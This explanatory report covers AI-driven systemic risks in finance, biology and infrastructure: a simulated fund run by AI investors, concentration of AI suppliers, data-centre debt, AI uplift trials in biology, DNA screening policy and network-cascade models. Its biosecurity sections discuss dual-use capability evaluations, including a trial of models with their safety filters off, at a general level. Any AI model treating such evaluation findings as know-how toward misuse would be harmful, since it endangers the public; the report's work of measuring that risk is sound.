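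Since then, regulators have made trading halts more systematic. Most large American shares cannot trade more than 5% away from their recent average price, and if a share stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. The whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% it closes for the day. The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

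Trading halts can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned, partly because halts in those shares made it hard to tell what the funds were worth. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

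A trading halt gives buyers time but does not reduce anyone's debt. A fund over its borrowing limit will still have to sell when trading resumes, unless its lenders agree to wait. Halts work best on an exchange, where one operator can stop all trading. Many bonds and loans change hands privately, and no single operator can stop customers from moving money between banks.

### AI investors in a simulated run

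In a run, investors all ask for their money back at once, which can force a healthy fund to sell its assets cheaply. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested whether AI investors would cause a run.

Fifty investors each own one share of a fund. Thirty are AI programs, which can withdraw now and receive 1, or wait. The other twenty always wait. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out, so each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. If W investors withdraw, each of the others receives

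2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. When θ is 0.6, waiting pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws, exactly 1 if twenty investors do, and 0.79 if twenty-nine do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others will do. Withdrawing is always better when θ is below 0.5, and waiting is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between these values, it makes sense to wait if everyone else waits and to withdraw if everyone else withdraws.

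Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, with copies of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model from 2025. Each Q-learner kept a score for each choice and, after every round, moved the score of the choice it had made a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. The Q-learners trained for 500,000 rounds, making fewer and fewer random choices. Each copy of DeepSeek R1 received the rules as text and decided separately.

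The Q-learners and the language models both withdrew when the fund was weak and waited when it was strong. In the middle range, all the Q-learners switched from withdrawing to waiting at a θ of about 0.56, while the language models were split.

The difference between the Q-learners and the language models became much larger when the fund could default. Here θ was the probability that the fund's investments paid 2 instead of nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, and the language models behaved almost the same way. But the Q-learners all withdrew whenever θ was below about 0.85, even when waiting had a higher average payoff regardless of what the others did.

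*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the research, attributes this to the "hot stove effect". The effect is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a learner's score for waiting has settled at 1.6. Each default cuts the score by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from withdrawing. The chance that any five rounds are all defaults is about 1 in 3,100, but such streaks are bound to occur in a long training run. The learner then withdraws and rarely tries waiting again, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Because the learners all own the same fund, a streak of defaults can lead them all to withdraw at once.

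When losses were limited so that investors still received 0.75 after a default, with the average payoff unchanged, the Q-learners no longer withdrew in cases where waiting was always better. Slower learning only delayed the runs.

The language models disagreed because they made different assumptions about one another. When θ was 0.55, some predicted that everyone would see the benefit of waiting, so they waited. Others, given identical instructions, assumed that each investor was equally likely to wait or withdraw, or prepared for the worst, and withdrew. Sharing a model therefore does not always lead to the same action, although copies of one model usually gave the same answer in the earlier experiment with city names. Removing the references to a fund and its investors from the instructions led to fewer withdrawals, which suggests that a small change in wording could affect many investors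 who use the same software.

The language models largely stopped disagreeing when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. They all adopted the same kind of rule, withdrawing if the estimate fell below a certain level, which made them more predictable. Q-learners with imprecise estimates and no risk of default withdrew more often than theory predicted, but the differences in their information often kept them from all withdrawing at once.

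The language models may have done well partly because the problem was familiar. When given private estimates, many named the branch of game theory that economists use to solve it. Investors in a real run do not receive a formula for their payoffs or a precise description of what others know. The experiment does show that two programs with the same goal and information can differ greatly in how readily they join a run. It cannot show whether AI investors would cause more runs than human ones, because it used a very basic learning algorithm and did not mix the two kinds of AI or include people.

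Bank deposits may be more exposed than funds, because most customers can withdraw them at any time. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, without using AI agents. Barr warned that agents could spot a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move money immediately, according to TNOnline's *Fed* (2026). CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* adds that a bank may be unable to tell whether a customer authorised an agent.

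Suppose a bank can pay out 15% of its deposits immediately and another 20% after a day, by borrowing against its assets. It would survive withdrawals of 30% spread over a week, but not within an hour. Deposit insurance removes much of the reason to run, because insured depositors would lose little if the bank failed. But an AI agent managing an insured account could still move the money for a slightly higher interest rate, and thousands of similar agents might all move it to the same bank.

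### How much banks depend on the same suppliers

Banks that never trade with one another can still fail together if they use the same AI supplier. A 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that three quarters used AI, and that outside suppliers provided about a third of the systems. The three most common suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Only 2% of the systems made decisions entirely by themselves.

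These figures show substantial dependence on a few companies, especially for cloud computing. They are less useful for judging the damage from a failure, which depends on what the AI does. Losing an AI that approves card payments stops sales, which is more serious than the inconvenience of losing one that drafts reports. More recent evidence is patchy. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), an ECB paper published on November 18, 2026 found that banks and asset managers were using AI more for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. The paper also warns that adoption surveys are hard to compare because they define AI differently and cover different kinds of firms.

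Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. This figure measures how much trading is automated, not how many algorithms use the same model. Many trading programs only split up orders that a person has already decided to place.

Warnings about AI in finance go beyond what has been measured. The ECB paper argues that firms relying on the same AI supplier can be exposed to the same failure, even if they use its AI for different tasks. A bank that doesn't use AI itself could also suffer losses from an AI outage if its borrowers depend on the supplier.

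*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, ranks the features of AI that could make a financial crisis worse. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by the small number of suppliers, the similarity of models, people's excessive trust in them, and speed. The ranking is based on expert judgement, not measurements of past losses. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named dependence on a few suppliers and similar behaviour in markets among its main concerns.

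Regulators can reasonably act on such warnings before a crisis provides better data, particularly since most AI developers are outside financial supervision. But no one has yet shown that a shared AI model caused a serious financial crisis. The strongest evidence that shared suppliers are dangerous comes from failures in ordinary software, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update.

### Lending decisions, fraud and early warnings

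A shared error in credit scoring would take longer to appear than an outage. Suppose ten banks use the same supplier's model, which was trained on data from a decade of strong tourism and therefore underestimates the risk of lending to hotels. Each bank lends only a little more to hotels, and its loans still look well spread. When tourism falls, all ten lose money together. If the supplier then retrains the model on the new losses, all ten may refuse to renew hotel loans at once, which could bankrupt hotels that would otherwise have survived.

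A more accurate model could also prevent many bad loans, and banks hold capital to absorb losses on the rest. The danger is greatest when all banks believe they hold enough capital because they rely on the same model's prediction of small losses.

AI has a clearer record of benefits in detecting fraud. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year, though this is the department's own estimate and does not show what older methods would have recovered. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, ran a more controlled test in 2025 using simulated payments. An AI that looked for patterns across the whole payment system, instead of one bank at a time, helped banks find 12% more accounts used by criminals, and 26% more when the criminals used methods the banks had not seen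 before.

A fraud filter shared by many banks can catch a thief who moves money through five of them and may look harmless to each one. But it can also block many honest payments at once. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and the filter catches 90% of the fraud while wrongly blocking 0.5% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it stops 900 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments. If a faulty update makes it block 20% of honest payments, it stops about 200,000 of them. Affected customers could use a card from another bank, unless that bank had installed the same update.

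Central banks also use AI to look for signs of financial trouble. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* (2026) describes an ECB study in which language models analysed the bank's own stability reports from 2004 to 2025. The models found stronger warnings in periods of stress such as the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. This check is useful but easy to pass, because models trained on recent text have also learned how those crises turned out. The ECB has since built an indicator that uses financial news to estimate the likelihood and severity of future shocks. Its value will depend on whether it gives warnings early enough to act on without too many false alarms.

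### The debt behind data centres

AI also affects finance as an investment. A developer might borrow $1 billion to build a data centre because a large technology company has agreed to rent it for 15 years. The local utility builds a substation and power lines, expecting the site's payments to cover their cost over decades. If demand for AI is lower than expected, the developer may be unable to repay its lenders, and the utility may have to recover its costs from other customers.

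The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 examined debt connected with advanced computing. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of it by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. This debt made up about 31% of new borrowing by financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6%. Habertürk (2026) reports that publicly traded debt of this kind totalled more than $1.1 trillion. Private loans add an amount that nobody can measure precisely.

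The seven companies at the centre of the boom are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Barr expected their ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026 and said their other obligations could reach $3 trillion or more. Mint (2026) reports that these other obligations consisted of more than $2 trillion in contracts and guarantees, including energy contracts, and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun. Schroeder's account instead includes ordinary debt in the $3 trillion.

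Adding the two figures would exaggerate what the companies owe. The $3 trillion is the most they could have to pay, and it counts a payment due in 15 years the same as one due tomorrow. For example, rent of $100 million a year for 15 years totals $1.5 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth only about $970 million today. The companies will also receive something in return, such as electricity or the use of a building.

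Guarantees on the resale value of AI chips could be more troublesome. Some companies borrow against their chips, and the chipmaker or a cloud company may promise the lender that the chips will keep a certain value. If that value is $40 million and the borrower defaults when the chips would sell for only $15 million, the guarantor owes the lender $25 million. Chips lose value quickly when better ones appear or demand for AI falls, so in a slump the guarantor would have to pay just as its own sales were falling.

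Chipmakers and large cloud companies have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and smaller cloud firms, which spend much of the money on the investors' chips and services. Barr and others call this circular financing. If a chipmaker invests $5 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $5 billion before any outside customer has paid for AI. The arrangement can work if customers arrive later, but if they don't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a buyer.

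Mint reports that the largest American banking groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the technology companies, data-centre developers, financing vehicles and utilities involved. Much of this is probably safe, because a loan to Microsoft is far less risky than a loan to a start-up with one customer. UA.News notes that riskier debt may end up with insurers, private lenders and funds that buy high-risk bonds. Barr warned that nervous investors may sell more widely if they can't tell who holds the risk.

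Barr was less concerned about direct losses, because the debt behind the AI boom was still limited. He worried more that a sharp fall in AI shares could force leveraged hedge funds into "self-reinforcing fire sales", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. He also said the boom might simply continue.

Investors have become more cautious. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that closer links between AI companies and lenders would increase losses if share prices fell. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt had risen from less than $40,000 to about $120,000 in four months, according to Sada El-Balad's report on the warning (2025). By November 2026, some lenders were reluctant to take on more AI debt and some companies had shelved bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names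 AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. An American banking regulator warned the same month that local opposition to data centres could also cause losses for banks (Hill, 2026, *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom*).

The most widely reported figure from the Federal Reserve's report is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from a survey of only 23 people or firms. Of these, 20 (87%) named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. They were also answering about several risks at once, including cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices.

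### When prices fall but AI still works

AI companies can lose much of their value even if their technology works. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion after DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model cheaply, which made investors doubt that developers would need so many chips. No technology had failed, and AI had if anything become more useful. Similarly, many investors in fibre-optic cables lost their money after the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, but the cables later carried internet traffic.

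An AI service can also fail without much effect on share prices. Amazon's shares rose on the day of its long cloud outage in October 2025. Backup systems and a second supplier help with an outage, but a fund that has borrowed too much to buy technology shares needs more capital or less debt.

A fall in valuations can still affect the real economy. Data-centre construction has contributed a good deal to recent American growth, so if it stopped suddenly, building firms and equipment makers would cut jobs. Households whose savings had shrunk would also spend less. Some of the new substations and power lines would quickly be put to other uses, but Barr warned that in some areas this could take years.

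A financial collapse could also interrupt AI services. Many smaller AI companies depend on investors' money to pay for computing, and some may have trouble refinancing loans due between 2027 and 2029. If such a company ran out of money, a bank that uses its model to check payments could lose access at short notice, even if the model had never made a serious mistake.

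## Biology: cheaper design, automated laboratories and misuse

AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. AI in biology is similarly dual-use, meaning that the same tools and knowledge can serve medicine or cause harm. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the American standards agency NIST, applies the term to made-to-order DNA, which speeds up drug research but could be misused deliberately or by accident.

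### Cheaper experiments

Biologists design, make and test something, then use the results to improve the design. AI design tools can propose thousands of molecules and predict which are worth testing. Specialised companies make DNA to order, and some laboratories print their own with benchtop machines. In an automated laboratory, robots run the tests and software selects what to try next.

The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes two results from 2026. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Ingredient costs for a standard protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, although people still had to keep the laboratory running. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses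 infect only bacteria and may lead to new treatments, but the work shows that AI can help design a complete virus.

### More experiments, more accidents

Cheaper experiments add to the risk even if no laboratory depends on any other. The expected number of harmful incidents is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of harm in each. The table uses invented round numbers for accidents that start an outbreak.

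| Situation | Risky experiments per year | Chance that one starts an outbreak | Average time between outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 years |
| Ten times as many experiments | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 years |
| Ten times as many, each five times safer | 1 million | 1 in 50 million | 50 years |
| Ten times as many, each ten times safer | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 100 years |

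In the third row, every laboratory is much safer, yet outbreaks happen twice as often as they did at first. Robots may well make fewer mistakes than tired students, so safety could keep up with the number of experiments, but this isn't guaranteed.

AI could increase both the number of people who try to use biology to cause deliberate harm and their chance of success. If both doubled, the expected number of successful attacks would quadruple. How many people would try is very uncertain, because few want to start an epidemic and cost may not be what stops those who do.

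The number of outbreaks that begin in laboratories rises in proportion to the amount of laboratory work. Unlike a cascade, this risk has no critical threshold, and stocks of spare parts do not prevent these outbreaks. Once an outbreak has begun, it behaves like a cascade. It grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects fewer than one.

### How much AI helps beginners

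Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from AI "uplift". METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But answering questions is much easier than laboratory work, where a beginner has to handle living material and recognise when something has gone wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the best language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, using harmless materials for tasks that resemble steps in making a virus.

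Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, so the trial found no sign that AI helped beginners finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own commentary, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed this result. Success at all three tasks is rare even when each is fairly manageable, since someone with a 40% chance at each completes all three only about 6% of the time.

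The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

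These results make a very large benefit to beginners unlikely, at least from mid-2025 models, but they do not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to finish, and because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. AI might help with these tasks too, but they would give a beginner many more chances to fail.

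Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does. Poor advice was another obstacle. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong answers. Better models could remove this obstacle even if the participants' manual skill did not improve.

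Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer than when it is in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that on eight sets of biological tasks, beginners using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The table combines some of the comparisons listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) with a newer trial from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

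| Published | Kind of task and AI | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Planning, unnamed models | 15 teams | No significant benefit |
| 2024 | Questions about biological threats, GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | At most a mild benefit, not significant |
| 2026 | Biology on a computer, mid-2025 models | 57 beginners | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | Laboratory work, mid-2025 models | 153 beginners | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
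| 2026 | Planning, Beam compared with Kimi K3 | 20 beginners | No significant difference |

It may also be more useful to watch people with training than beginners, because they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, and they need less help to begin with. Anthropic's 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, which also measured planning, found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. If automated laboratories take over more of the bench work, computer skills will matter more and the laboratory trial will become a less reliable guide.

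### What developers concluded

Anthropic judges its models against one threshold for help with existing chemical or biological weapons and another for help with novel ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

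Known and new pathogens call for different defences. A supplier can check an order against a list of known pathogens, and doctors may already have a test or vaccine for them. There might be no test or vaccine for a new pathogen, but its maker would need both a good design and experiments to find out whether it worked. Anthropic's judgement about known weapons makes the safeguards on its models very important, and outsiders cannot fully check that judgement or the one about new weapons.

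The *Beam Model Technical Report* reaches a more reassuring conclusion on weaker evidence. Its trial compared how much Beam and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, helped beginners plan. The report concludes that neither model gives beginners material help, though it notes that 20 participants are very few and that one unusual result had a large effect. A trial this small cannot establish that conclusion. The comparison it describes also had no group without AI, so it could at best show that Beam helped no more than a model already available.

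A company deciding on a single release can reasonably compare the new model with the previous one, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is free to download. But if each model helps 10% more than the one before, ten releases multiply the help by about 2.6, even though no single comparison looks alarming.

### Checking orders for DNA

A biological design can do no harm until someone turns it into physical material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore describes DNA suppliers as one of the few points where a check can stop a dangerous project. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. An automated laboratory that works for outside customers is another checkpoint, because its staff can see what customers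 want to do as well as what they have bought.

American rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening have changed repeatedly. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An executive order in 2025 cancelled that requirement and promised a replacement. In June 2026, scientists, technologists, former White House officials and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

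The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test their screening software, and new benchtop machines must not run jobs that approved software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

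Screening requirements apply to federal grantees but not to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many large suppliers already screen every customer, but this costs money, and a supplier with only private customers can skip it and charge less. Firms have the same incentive to cut spare stock. Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federal grantees, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one that covers every supplier.

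Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the US policy on synthetic DNA with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out machines already in use and applies only in the United States. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards anyway to keep American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

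*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work that also helped pay for the laboratory trial. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% to recognise dangerous ones in realistic tests. If 80% screen and nine in ten of those recognise a dangerous order, screening would stop 72% of dangerous orders sent to suppliers at random. Expected misuse would fall by the same share if nothing else changed, but it would still rise overall if attempts increased more than about 3.6 times.

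Screening software also needs updating as AI design improves. In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that common screening software missed some AI-designed proteins in computer tests. The researchers did not show that these proteins would be dangerous, and software companies had released fixes before the study appeared. Hindustan Times uses the case to argue that someone has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them.

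### A shock to every sector

An outbreak is a common-cause shock because it reaches every sector through the people who work there. During Covid-19, competing firms lost staff at the same time, whereas a software fault can affect one firm and leave its competitors untouched. In the spring of 2020, outbreaks at American meat plants cut the slaughter of cattle and pigs by about a third, and some farmers had to kill healthy animals that no plant could take. Over Christmas 2021, airlines cancelled thousands of flights because crews were ill, while hospitals lost nurses just as patients arrived. In one week of January 2022, about 3.6 million Americans were off work sick, a record.

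Healthy people also stayed at home, because schools had closed or governments had told them to. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, much more than in the financial crisis of 2009. A pathogen that does not spread from person to person can harm few people and still be costly. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, but 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and cleaning postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times.

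Medical supplies ran short because hospitals around the world wanted them at once. In March 2020 the World Health Organization reported that the price of surgical masks had risen sixfold and the price of tighter-fitting N95 masks had tripled. China, which had made about half the world's masks before the pandemic, now needed them itself. The American emergency stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Having several suppliers protects a firm well when one of them fails, but does little when demand for all of them rises together.

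The study of French companies found that firms with more stock coped better in the early months. But few firms could store enough for a pandemic that lasted years.

### Whether automation would help

Robots don't catch diseases, so an automated warehouse keeps most of its output when many staff are ill, as in the earlier flu example. Automation also lets the remaining staff work further apart, which slows the spread of infection. In a severe pandemic, driverless lorries and automated food plants could keep essential goods moving while most people stayed at home. This is one of the better arguments that an AI-run economy would be sturdier than today's.

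AI currently offers less of this protection because most of its uses are in office work, much of which people did from home during Covid-19. The protection will come mainly from robots and driverless vehicles, which few industries have enough of yet.

Automation also makes a site depend on a few specialists. Suppose an automated port has five control engineers and needs four each day to operate. If each is absent 3% of the time, the port has too few on less than 1% of days. If a pandemic raises absence to 20%, it has too few on 26% of days, even if the engineers do not infect one another. A port that relies on hundreds of dockers would lose about 20% of its output every day, which is easier to plan around than complete stoppages. Training a sixth engineer would cut the automated port's stoppages during the pandemic to about 10% of days.

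A long pandemic could also wear down the machines, because closed borders delay spare parts and keep foreign technicians away.

AI may help stop an outbreak before it gets that far. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's use in defence deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. AI can look for unusual patterns in hospital records or genetic material from sewage. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means finding it at an eighth of the size, when tracing every contact may still be possible.

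An early warning helps only if someone acts on it. On December 31, 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot, which uses AI to scan news and official reports, alerted its customers to an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. ProMED, a service run by human experts, had warned of it the day before. Most governments still took few serious measures for weeks, partly because most reports of unusual illness are not followed by a major outbreak. A system with fewer false alarms might therefore save more time than a slightly faster one.

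Vaccine development shows a similar limit. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within two days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in early December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of those eleven months, so even instant design would have saved very little time. AI could save more by designing vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance, choosing better trial sites or finding faults in production. The factories would still have to exist before the outbreak, and they would be little used in most years.

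## How failures cross sectors and how long recovery takes

A pandemic affects workers in every sector, while a power cut disrupts equipment in almost all of them. A power cut can also make the grid itself harder to restore, because the engineers who restart power stations rely on phones and computers that need electricity. The harm from a power cut depends largely on whether power comes back before batteries, fuel and other stocks run out.

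### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) worked out what can happen when two networks depend on each other. In their example, every power station needs a computer to control it, and every computer needs electricity from a power station. A power station or computer works only if it is connected to the main body of its own network and its partner in the other network works.

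Suppose a storm knocks out some power stations. The computers they supplied stop, which cuts other computers off from the main network. Those computers stop too, along with the power stations they control, and this cuts off more power stations. The failure goes back and forth between the power stations and the computers until nothing else fails.

In the main version of the model, parts have random links to others in their own network, k on average. A share p of parts survives the first shock, and S is the share still working at the end. For a single network,

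S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

A part has kS links to working parts on average, so the chance that it has none is e^(−kS). It works if it survived the shock and has at least one such link. When two networks depend on each other completely, its partner needs a link to working parts as well, so the second condition applies twice:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

A single network keeps a working core as long as p, the fraction of its parts that survive the initial failure, is above 1/k, where k is the average number of links per part. If two networks depend on each other, p in the network where the failure starts must be above 2.4554/k. With four links per part, the single network keeps its core until 75% of its parts fail, while the two dependent networks collapse when about 39% of the parts in one of them fail.

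| Parts that fail at first | Still working, one network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The two arrangements perform almost equally well after small shocks, so experience with such shocks would not reveal how close the dependent networks were to collapse.

The collapse can also seem to be stopping before it speeds up again. If 40% of parts fail at first, Buldyrev and colleagues' equations give 53% still working after the first round, 43% after the second and 39% after the third. Around the eighth round, only about 1.5% of all parts fail per round. Then the losses grow, and by the fifteenth round no parts are working.

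Hubs, which are parts with many links, normally protect a network from random failures because most failures miss them. But when networks depend on each other, a hub in one may depend on a part with hardly any links in the other, and it fails when that part does. Buldyrev and colleagues found that dependent networks with a few large hubs were more vulnerable than those with the same number of links spread evenly.

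### Partial dependence

Most real networks depend on each other only partly. A phone mast needs electricity, but many power stations can run for a while without the phone network. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) extended the model to partial dependence and found that weaker dependence makes the collapse gradual. Suppose every part of a telecoms network needs the grid, and both networks have the same average number of links. If less than about 21% of the grid needs telecoms, the telecoms network shrinks steadily to nothing as the shock grows, while some of the grid keeps working, but above that share there is a sudden drop.

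This result means engineers can avoid an abrupt collapse without removing every dependence between networks. But it assumes random links, whereas power lines and cables mostly join neighbouring places. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) found that when both networks are square lattices, any dependence between them makes the collapse abrupt. Other physicists found around the same time that the collapse is gradual if each part depends on a nearby part of the other network, as a phone mast usually does.

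### Why engineers distrust these models

In the models, a part works if it is connected to the rest. Power grids are more complicated because electricity divides among all the available lines. When one line fails, the power it carried immediately shifts to the others and may overload a line hundreds of kilometres away that still has plenty of connections. A town cut off from the main grid would count as failed in the models, but it can keep its lights on if it has its own power station.

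In 2010 the engineers Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack compared measures based only on connections with simulations of how power flows, and concluded that the simpler measures can be misleading about where a grid is vulnerable. In 2017 Hines and other researchers simulated a grid whose control software used a communications network to reduce flows before lines overloaded. Closer links between the power and communications networks made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case they tested, which is the opposite of what the connection model predicted.

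The 2017 result supports the view that AI control could make infrastructure sturdier, as long as a communications failure does not also shut down power stations. Buldyrev and colleagues' model still helps explain how mutual dependence can produce a sudden collapse, but its 39% failure point is not a reliable estimate for a real grid.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power in less than half a minute, even though the connections between their power stations had not failed first. Voltage had been a problem all morning. Long lines tend to have high voltage when they carry little power, and they carry less on sunny days because local solar panels meet some of the demand. To keep voltage down, grid operators use generators and coils called shunt reactors to absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work.

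Just after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Spanish and French operators reduced the swings by connecting more lines and cutting exports to France. Both measures lightened the load on the lines, so voltage rose but stayed within limits.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar power because its protection detected excessive voltage. According to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, the voltage on the transmission side was then only 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435. Power stations that had been absorbing reactive power stopped doing so, and voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and a second after that 928 MW disconnected in five provinces. Smaller losses brought the total to about 2.5 GW.

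The loss of generation then pushed Spain and Portugal out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 the ordinary lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Three seconds later the Iberian grid collapsed. Automatic systems had cut off customers to make up for the missing generation, but this could not fix the high voltage and left the lines even more lightly loaded.

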